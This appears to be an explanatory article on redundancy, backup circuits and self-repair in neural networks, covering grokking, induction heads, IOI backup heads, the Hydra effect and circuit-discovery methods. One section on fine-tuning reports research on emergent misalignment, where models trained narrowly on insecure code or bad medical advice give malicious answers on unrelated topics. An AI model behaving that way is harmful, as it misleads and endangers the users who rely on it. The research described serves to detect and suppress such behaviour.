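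McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer made networks keep a handful of frequencies instead of all of them, but they could not explain why. A trainable embedding may force all the neurons to draw on the same limited set of circles, so that frequencies compete across the whole network instead of within each neuron.

The timing of circuit formation is also evidence against a simple race. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a 2023 research post, reports that circles in a modular addition network often formed in pairs or triples, which would be unlikely if each formed independently. One circle may speed up the growth of the next, because a circle is much more useful when another corrects its near misses.

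### A working mechanism that training removed

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers, using 30% of all possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. By epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network had memorised the training pairs almost perfectly but failed on new ones. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

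The circles had begun to form long before that. Nanda and colleagues tracked them by repeatedly removing the five key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training pairs. At first the removal made little difference, because the network relied on memorisation. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, removing them raised the loss more and more, although the intact network's training loss stayed flat. The network was shifting from memorisation to the circles.

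Then weight decay removed most of what remained of the memorised solution, because the circles could produce the same answers with smaller weights. Test accuracy jumped during this final cleanup. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks in this experiment never generalised.

For a while, then, the network had two quite different mechanisms for the training pairs, though memorisation was useless for new ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their Pizza network. Each of its three main circles had a companion that worked best on the pairs the main circle could not handle, but in the finished network the three companions alone scored only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions formed early to cover these gaps and that weight decay later weakened them, but they based this on the final weights and did not follow the companions through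 training.

Both cases involve unusually strong weight decay. Nanda and colleagues used a coefficient of 1, about ten times what developers of language models commonly use. A redundant mechanism may last much longer when weight decay puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

### Copying heads that add up

Language models often need to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "A 0 B 1 A", the natural continuation is 0. Transformers do this with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head in an early layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of 0 carries the information "comes after A". At the final A, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and copies the token there.

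In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how this circuit forms. They trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer on sequences like the one above, with images of handwritten characters in place of the letters. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to copy the right label from the sequence instead of memorising it. It eventually reached 99.99% accuracy.

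Several induction heads formed. One of them, Head 3, appeared first and became the strongest. Singh and colleagues then tested the heads in two ways:

- Removing any one head other than Head 3 had almost no effect.
- With Head 3 removed, the rest reached about 98%. With Head 3 as the only active head in its layer, the network also reached about 98%.

The isolation test shows that Head 3 can do nearly the whole job alone, and that the other heads can do so together. Without this test, you might conclude from the removals that seven of the heads were useless and that Head 3 hardly mattered. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, because each pushes the output towards the right label and the pushes add up. This is compatible with redundancy, because the push from Head 3 alone, or from the other heads together, can put the right label ahead.

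Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network needed several heads to learn. They retrained it from the same starting weights, keeping only one head in the second layer active throughout each run. In all eight runs, that head learned the task about as well as the full network did, but more slowly.

The other heads kept developing after Head 3 had learned the task. In the simplest path race, they would have stopped once the leading head had removed the error. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads do race to reduce the loss, but the results do not fit a pure race. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network, yet it was among the slowest to learn on its own. The presence of Head 3 may have helped it.

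One plausible source of help is the layer below. An induction head is useless until previous-token heads exist, and Singh and colleagues found three of these, each feeding several induction heads. They also identified three parts that must develop together: marking the previous token, matching the current token to the marks, and copying the label. When they supplied the first part ready-made, the sudden improvement in the loss took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. These results suggest that once Head 3's development had led the network to build previous-token heads, a second induction head would have had less to learn, but they do not test this directly.

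The shared layer also limits the redundancy, because removing three previous-token heads, rather than every induction head, could stop this network from copying. These three heads are themselves partly redundant, since each was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

### Two features that give the same answer

The copies of an induction head all do the same thing. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* tests whether a network will also learn two different ways to solve a task. Its images combine handwritten digits with ten background patterns. The digit and the pattern in each image have the same label, so either is enough to classify it. The patterns were chosen so that the two features would be about equally hard to learn.

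The network learned both mechanisms at similar rates. The researchers could switch off one and leave the other almost intact by moving the weights in a suitable direction. The loss was then roughly ten times as high as with both mechanisms active.

They explain the difference with a calculation. Suppose each mechanism gives the correct label a probability of 1 on 90% of images and spreads probability evenly over ten labels on the rest, and that the images one fails on are independent of the images the other fails on. An even spread over ten labels has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so either mechanism alone has an average loss of 0.23. Both fail on only 1% of images, so together they have an average loss of 0.023, a tenfold drop, while accuracy rises only from 91% to 99.1%.

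This is the clearest case of redundancy among the small networks, because the mechanisms use different information and each could handle most inputs. Gradient starvation did not prevent this, because each feature left some errors that the other could correct. The post predicts that networks will tend to learn both solutions when two are similarly difficult, but one purpose-built dataset cannot show how often ordinary training data allow two such solutions.

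### Training runs as replicates

A seed is the number that sets a network's random starting weights and often the order of its training data. Networks trained on the same task with different seeds are replicates, like the fly populations that adapted separately to the same heat.

Nanda and colleagues trained five networks in the same way. The main one used five frequencies and the others three or four:

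| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Only three frequencies appear twice, about as many as you would expect if each network had drawn its frequencies at random from the 56 available. Because the modulus is prime, renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency suits the task better than another. The real fly populations were more alike than random draws would have been.

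No frequency was necessary for the task, because other networks solved it without that frequency. But the main network's low loss depended on every one of its key frequencies. Comparing seeds shows which mechanisms training could have built, and ablation shows which ones a particular network depends on. Neither method can replace the other, because ten networks may solve a task in ten different ways even if each has only one way to solve it.

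When the alternatives are not equivalent, some turn up more often than others. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. The networks learned to represent each reordering as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gave the matrix for the combined reordering. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, and this task has six useful ones. Frequencies play the same role in modular addition.

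Across 50 seeds, all the networks used this general method, but they differed in which representations they learned and how many. Most learned two. The simple sign representation and the larger standard representation were the most common, and the largest of the six never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share general principles but their specific circuits are partly arbitrary.

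Even representations in the same network can differ greatly in importance. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, removing the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the sign raised it only to 0.0009. The sign only distinguishes reorderings made of an even number of swaps from those made of an odd number. That leaves 60 candidates, so the sign can make the standard representation's answer more certain but cannot replace that representation.

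Networks trained on harder tasks seem to vary less, at least in some respects. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) compared 3,400 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. The four tasks included storing bits and tracking a position. For each condition, the researchers trained 50 networks and compared their weights, how their internal activity changed over time, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training.

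When Huang and Rajan made a task harder, for example by adding more inputs and outputs or a longer delay, the networks became more similar in their activity and in their behaviour on the long sequences, but their weights grew further apart. Huang and Rajan suggest that harder tasks push networks further from their random starting weights and that the solutions are more widely scattered among the possible weights. Larger networks were more alike in activity, behaviour and weights when the strength of feature learning (how much training reshapes the internal activity) stayed the same.

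Researchers would therefore conclude that harder tasks have more solutions if they compared weights, but fewer if they compared activity. Geneticists met the same problem in bacteria that adapted through the same biochemical pathways but different mutations. The finding also concerns variation between networks. Even if harder tasks lead to similar activity in every network, each network could still produce that activity with one mechanism or several.

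### Fine-tuning works with what is already there

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The starting weights are no longer random, so the model may already have an ability and not need to build it. The closest genetic parallel is selection on standing variation.

In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning changes a model's underlying abilities. They used small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, including some they compiled from a written program. Fine-tuning often made an old ability seem to disappear, but the model usually still had it, hidden by a small change they called a wrapper. In some cases, deleting a few neurons restored the ability. Further training on a related task also restored it within a few steps, much faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

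A wrapper differs from a redundant mechanism because the wrapper and the old ability affect the output in opposite ways. Removing the wrapper uncovers the ability. Fine-tuning had changed how often the model used the ability.

Fine-tuning can also bring out unintended behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write code with hidden security flaws sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then produced it with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, and found that a very small change to the model was enough to cause it.

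That change was a rank-one adapter, which adds a correction to one weight matrix. The correction measures how far the incoming activation points in one direction and adds a proportional amount of one fixed vector to the output. It can strengthen or weaken something the model already represents, but it can do little to build a complicated new mechanism. The broad misbehaviour therefore probably relied on features from the original training.

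Soligo, Turner and colleagues next studied a version with nine such adapters. They used the difference between the model's average activations during harmful and harmless answers as a direction for misalignment. Removing that direction from the activations of other fine-tuned models sharply reduced their harmful answers too, even when those models were trained on different datasets and with larger adapters. Safety researchers hope to use such directions to detect or suppress bad behaviour.

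In the model with nine adapters, six contributed to misalignment in general and two mainly to bad advice on the topic of the training data. Several components wrote to a shared direction, and removing that direction blocked all of them at once, so the effect of removing it does not show that there was only one mechanism. A behaviour with many sources can depend on a single direction, just as many induction heads can depend on a few previous-token heads.

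The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than agreement between models pretrained from different random weights would be, because the fine-tuned models that shared the direction started from the same pretrained model and inherited the same features. Fruit fly populations founded from only two inbred strains likewise adapted through the same regions of the genome. To find out whether misalignment always takes this form, researchers would need to repeat the comparison across such separately pretrained models.

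A single pretrained model can learn either a narrow or a general solution to the same training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without becoming harmful elsewhere, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other topics. Without the penalty, gradient descent led to the general solution, which made the model harmful on other topics too but fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights.

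## What a language model does when part of a circuit is removed

Researchers can look for redundancy in a trained language model by removing part of a circuit and measuring how the other components respond. They have done this most often with the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

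### How GPT-2 picks the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified which attention heads perform this task in the smallest GPT-2. The model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and they measured its performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

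Their circuit has 26 heads, and its main path has three steps:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads attend less to "John" (the S stands for subject).
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

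Wang and colleagues then removed all three main name movers at once by mean ablation. They took the averages from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the replacement values carried no information about the answer. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4.

Other heads had made up for the loss. Wang and colleagues identified eight that had contributed little before but now strongly influenced the answer, and called them backup name mover heads. Four of them behave much like the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John". The two negative name movers also lowered the right name's logit less than before, and one even began to raise it.

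Gong and colleagues later measured this handover in more detail. Removing the name movers raised the backup heads' combined contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, so the backup heads were already weakly active in the intact model. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added up. When they removed the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when they removed the name movers alone, which confirms that the change in the backup heads had been supporting the answer.

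The response was also specific to removing the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed them and ranked heads by how much their effect grew, a documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, which is no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues' circuit, run on its own, reproduces 87% of the full model's score, but it does not include every head that can help. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model very differently, and found some that made the two scores differ by as much as 3.09. Other researchers have since found several different IOI circuits without first removing any part of the model.

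### Measuring self-repair

When later components change their output after an ablation and make up part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair. To measure it, they compare two effects of the ablation:

total effect = output after the ablation − normal output

direct effect = output after the ablation with all other components held fixed − normal output

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

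*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution.

Self-repair can also be negative. If later components depend on the head's output and work badly without it, the logit might fall by 0.8, giving a self-repair of −0.3. Repair and this kind of breakage can happen together, and the measure gives only the net result. The measure is also of little use for early components, which mostly affect the output by passing information to later ones, so their direct effect is close to zero even when the model cannot work without them.

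### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, with seven billion parameters and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and recorded the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability. They then applied resample ablation to its 32 attention layers, one at a time.

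When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Late MLP layers also contributed part of the 70%. In the intact model, these layers often lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After an ablation there was less to erase, so the layers lowered the logit less. The MLPs' share of the response grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and for layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it.

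Erasure can hide the effect of an ablation even when there is no backup. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and a later one subtracts whatever the first one added. The total is 0 with or without the first component, so ablating it appears to do nothing. A true backup would also hide the effect of the ablation, but it would keep the total at 5.

### Two mechanisms that need no spare circuit

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when only one head is removed. They ablated individual heads in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and for each head studied the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied between heads and, for the same head, varied widely from one token to the next. On some tokens the repair exceeded the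 loss, so the model favoured the right token more strongly without the head than with it.

Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, S, before the model converts it into logits. A head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

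change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling has offset more than half of the loss, although no later head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this figure rough because they had to cap extreme percentages for single tokens at 0 and 100.

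Rescaling multiplies every token's logit by nearly the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks first. It also has less effect on a score that is the difference between two logits. A factor of 1.02 adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.07 to GPT-2's logit difference of 3.56. This may be why Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backup heads still grew in importance by about 80% as much when LayerNorm could not rescale.

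Single neurons carry out the other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. But the neuron could never have produced the answer, because it only reduced the head's effect.

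A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they studied. Which neurons responded depended on the text.

Attention heads can also compensate for a removed component by suppressing a signal less. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of GPT-2's negative name movers on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which helps the model predict "war". In the IOI task, removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative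 heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair among later heads.

When the name movers copy a name, their output makes the backup heads attend less to that name. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it to the output. This is redundancy in the full sense, because the backup heads supply the answer themselves, but it covers only the last step of the circuit. The backup heads still need the earlier heads to indicate which name to copy.

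### Repair in newer and larger models

These early results come from GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and from models of 2023 or earlier. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether they hold as models grow. They used the IOI task and six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed the heads that retrieve the name and divided the response into parts:

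fall in score = lost contribution − released suppression − backup response − rescaling

When ten such heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the other components restored 0.97 of the lost logits. The backup response accounted for 0.51, released suppression for 0.32 and rescaling for 0.14.

Gupta and colleagues adjusted the removal in each Pythia model so that the models lost similar contributions. They then repeated it with the main backup heads fixed at their normal outputs, and again with the suppression heads fixed as well. The table gives the results in logits, where a negative number means the score rose.

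| Model | Lost contribution | Fall in score | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In the three larger ones, between 54% and 68% of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to release, since its suppression heads normally lower the score by about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model.

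Backup heads still compensated in the 12B model, where holding them fixed increased the fall from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the changes in all the remaining heads, apart from the suppression heads, added up to only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the response may be spread over so many heads that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel. It took one head to account for 90% of the helpful changes in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model.

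Self-repair therefore persists in larger models but does not seem to get stronger. The evidence for a decline is limited to one narrow task. Gupta and colleagues had only one trained model of each size, so they could not measure how much repair varies between training runs. All the models are also small by 2026 standards.

### Why repair exists

Gradient descent trains the network with all its attention heads in place, so a component that acted only after a head was removed would not lower the training loss. Self-repair therefore needs an explanation.

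Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout may cause self-repair, since it could reward a network for coping without some of its parts. But DeepMind trained the model that McGrath and colleagues studied without dropout, and it still repaired itself. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, and the smallest one in the table made up for its whole loss. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still increase it. Training the same model with and without dropout would test this. McGrath and colleagues also conjectured that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks a component, creating a kind of natural dropout, but they did not test the idea.

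A different explanation is iterative inference, the idea that each layer corrects the remaining errors in a provisional answer held in the residual stream. On this view, several heads may be able to copy a name, but the later ones do so only if the name is still missing from the stream.

Rushing and Nanda report some evidence for this. The backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so they don't act only as backups. They also copy names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream as it was before the name movers wrote to it. When Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to its input, some heads contributed less, as if their output were no longer needed. However, they saw no sign of repair for previous-token heads or induction heads. A task with several dependent steps is also hard to describe as repeated correction of a draft.

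The remaining explanation is that repair is a side effect of suppression, which is useful in the intact model. The suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied lowers the model's loss on ordinary text, partly by making the model less overconfident. Gupta and colleagues found a possible reason why small models have more suppression. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead peaked before the last layer and then shrank, while in the two largest it was greatest at the output. Suppression may correct this overshoot. Suppression and overshoot broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits the idea but does not prove it.

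Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply removing this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

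contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and γ, the slope, is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend in the line. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a straight line, all with negative slopes.

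The straight line is good evidence that these components do not detect an ablation and then switch on. They could still serve as backups, because a component that responds passively may be able to support the behaviour by itself. For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −1.5 normally contributes −0.5, which opposes the answer. When the signal is gone, it contributes 1, using information that reaches it by other routes.

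Suppression is the best-supported explanation for the part of self-repair in which components stop opposing a signal. The heads that supply the answer probably exist for a different reason. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts with different roles across all text can look redundant on one narrow task. The IOI backup heads fit this account, since they are a mixed group and some copy names elsewhere. The account also agrees with work on gradient starvation, which implies that a second mechanism forms more easily when the first fails on some inputs.

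### Searching again after removing a circuit

If a model has a complete second circuit for a task, researchers should be able to remove the first and find the second. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried this with the distinction models make between people and things. A sentence that begins "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should continue with something like a storm. They scored each model by taking its average logit across over 400 nouns for people and subtracting its average logit across a similar number of inanimate nouns.

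Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components by importance in GPT-2, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, then took the smallest circuit in each model with a faithfulness of at least 85%. That circuit contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. They then removed the circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best circuit they could find had a faithfulness below 0.05% in all four models.

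Removing just the 20 most important connections had nearly the same effect:

| Model | Faithfulness of the full model without the 20 connections | Best circuit found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The two columns are almost equal because the models could hardly do the task without these connections, so a second search had little left to find. The damage was specific to these connections, since faithfulness never fell below 58% when Punzo and colleagues removed many other sets of 20 highly ranked connections.

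This result need not contradict the IOI results, because the two experiments removed different parts of the circuit. Wang and colleagues removed the heads that perform the last step and left the earlier steps intact, so the backup heads still received the information they needed. Punzo and colleagues removed either the whole path or its most important connections, and one of the highest-ranked connections ran from the input to the first MLP layer. If several later mechanisms rely on that layer to process the verb, cutting the connection disables all of them. The three previous-token heads in Singh and colleagues' copying network were a similar bottleneck.

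The animacy result is therefore strong evidence against a compact second circuit that runs from the verb to the answer independently of the first. It provides much less evidence about whether individual steps have backups. Punzo and colleagues also note that their search could have missed a mechanism spread thinly over many connections, or one that only a different dataset or measure would reveal.

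To find backups for a single step, researchers need to remove that step and nothing else. Gong and colleagues did this for induction heads in eight models other than GPT-2. In all eight, the heads their search selected after the removal restored more of the missing behaviour than random heads did. But in three of the eight, the selected heads did no better than the model's next-strongest induction heads. The backup for an induction head may therefore often be another induction head, which researchers could have found without removing anything.

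## Many circuits found for one task

Punzo and colleagues removed a circuit from each of four language models and could not find a second one. When researchers leave the first circuit in place and search again, they easily find a second, and sometimes twenty. But a circuit counts as found if it can do the task, whether or not the full model relies on it, so finding twenty circuits does not show that the model has twenty ways to do the task.

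### How researchers search for circuits

The smallest GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges between its components, so nobody can test every subset of them. Researchers use three kinds of shortcut:

- **Pruning.** A method called ACDC works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the output hardly changes, the edge stays off for the rest of the search.
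- **Attribution.** Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the slope of the model's score for that value, and keeps the edges with the largest results.
- **Learned masks.** Every edge gets an adjustable number that determines how likely the search is to keep it. Gradient descent trains these numbers while the model's own weights stay fixed.

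Pruning can give different circuits for the same model if the model has redundant parts. Suppose parts A and B can each do a job alone. If the pruning algorithm ACDC tests A first, it removes A because the model's output doesn't change without it. B is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have kept A instead.

The order in which ACDC examines attention heads affects which circuit it finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only this order within each layer of GPT-2. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

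### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used learned masks on the IOI task, where the model must continue a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 50%. They set the values carried by all edges outside the circuit to zero.

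After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing its edges:

loss = task error + a × edges kept + b × success of the complement + c × edges reused

The constants a, b and c set the strength of each penalty. The penalty on the complement favours circuits that the model needs to do the task.

The search produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. Each scored 100% on its own. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty for reusing edges, two searches produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

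A and B differ more in their connections than in their components. Each uses about 70% of the model's components, and of the components that appear in either circuit, 64% appear in both. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for tests of grammar and for a task about documenting code, where the two circuits' connections overlapped by between 5% and 11%.

Chen and colleagues also ran the IOI search 20 times, penalising overlap with earlier circuits. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, almost a quarter of the model's total, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. They concluded that the searches do not converge on a common core.

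That conclusion is too strong. Each search is noisy, so the set of edges common to all of them shrinks quickly as searches are added, even if a core exists. An edge that each search has a 90% chance of keeping has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The 11 edges that did appear every time scored over 90% on their own, so the common core is tiny but can do most of the task.

### Removing one of the two circuits

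Chen and colleagues also measured how well the model does without each circuit.

| Active edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Circuit A only | 100% |
| Circuit B only | 100% |
| Everything except A | 46.2% |
| Everything except B | 45.8% |

When A is removed from an otherwise intact model, accuracy falls to about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remain. B is sufficient alone, but it is not redundant in the usual sense, because it does not keep the behaviour going without A.

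This is an inference from the published figures, and Chen and colleagues interpret them differently. They regard the failure of the complement as a sign that each circuit is good. In their view, both circuits are active whenever the model does the task and each supports it independently, unlike the backup heads in earlier work on self-repair, which mainly matter after an ablation. They describe the task as depending on many "competing, partially redundant mechanisms", with each search finding only one of them.

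The model can need A even when B can do the task alone. Suppose that A adds 3 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, B also adds 3, and the rest of the model subtracts 4. The full model has a lead of 2 and answers correctly. Without A, the lead is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model gives the wrong name. Either circuit alone has a lead of 3, because the search switches off the rest of the model as well as the other circuit.

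GPT-2 does contain components that oppose the right name, so this explanation is plausible. Another explanation is that removing A also removes the 96 edges it shares with B, and B may not work without them. Researchers could distinguish the two by removing only the 1,062 edges that A does not share with B, which would leave all of B in place. If accuracy stayed high, B would be a spare for that part of A, and the shared edges would explain the earlier failure. If accuracy fell, the rest of the model would be interfering with B.

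The result is also limited evidence against redundancy in general. The search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, so it may have selected edges that several mechanisms depend on. GPT-2 could still have spare components that compensate for smaller removals, as the backup name mover heads do. Those heads are better evidence of redundancy than the discovery of A and B, because the behaviour survived an actual removal.

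### Why there are so many sufficient circuits

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that each edge contributes a fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's output depends on the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,500 has more than 1,900 digits. If there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. With enough circuits, some such pair will also share few edges. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, a small difference in output does not change the answer.

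The counting step proves only that two circuits agree with each other, possibly on a wrong answer. The proof separately assumes that their outputs are close to the full model's.

Even where the theorem applies, it counts subsets, not mechanisms. Suppose a single mechanism consists of 100 edges, each adding 1 to the right name's lead, and nothing opposes them. Any 50 of these edges give the right answer, so a researcher could split the mechanism into two circuits that share no edges and both score 100%. The number of possible circuits is enormous, even though there is only one mechanism.

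A looser scoring rule makes it easier to find different circuits for the same task. Chen and colleagues tested this with Edge Pruning, another mask-learning method. When a circuit only had to favour the right name, 35 of the 644 edges found in at least one run were found in every run. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for all possible tokens, 226 of 787 were. The stricter rule excludes circuits that get the right answer but otherwise behave unlike the model.

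### Three edges that can each be removed alone

Chen and colleagues then searched within the 11 common edges for the smallest circuit that still worked. Three edges scored 86.7% with everything else set to zero. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 in layer 10 (counting layers from 0), then to the output.

That head is one of GPT-2's negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's logit. It may favour the right name here because the chain supplies the information that the head copies or suppresses, but not the information that determines where it attends. It should therefore attend to all tokens equally. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head would suppress the wrong name about twice as much, leaving the right one ahead. This is a conjecture, and Chen and colleagues do not propose it. If it is correct, the smallest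 circuit solves the task in a way that the intact model does not.

They also removed the three edges from the full model, in every combination.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Removing two edges together lowers performance by about 68 percentage points more than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. This indicates redundancy, and Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable.

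But the three edges are links in one chain, so removing any of them already breaks it. The model still scores at least 99.8% with the chain broken, so it does not need the chain. Removing a second edge should do no further damage to that route, so the additional damage must come from other routes that use the same edges. This is plausible for the edge into the first MLP layer, which feeds most later components. It is harder to explain for the two edges on either side of the attention head, because a head in layer 10 can affect the answer through only a few later components. Chen and colleagues do not explain the pattern, and the experiment is worth repeating before anyone draws much from it.

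An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance. The remaining components give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on more than two thirds of the prompts, so they must still carry information that distinguishes the names.

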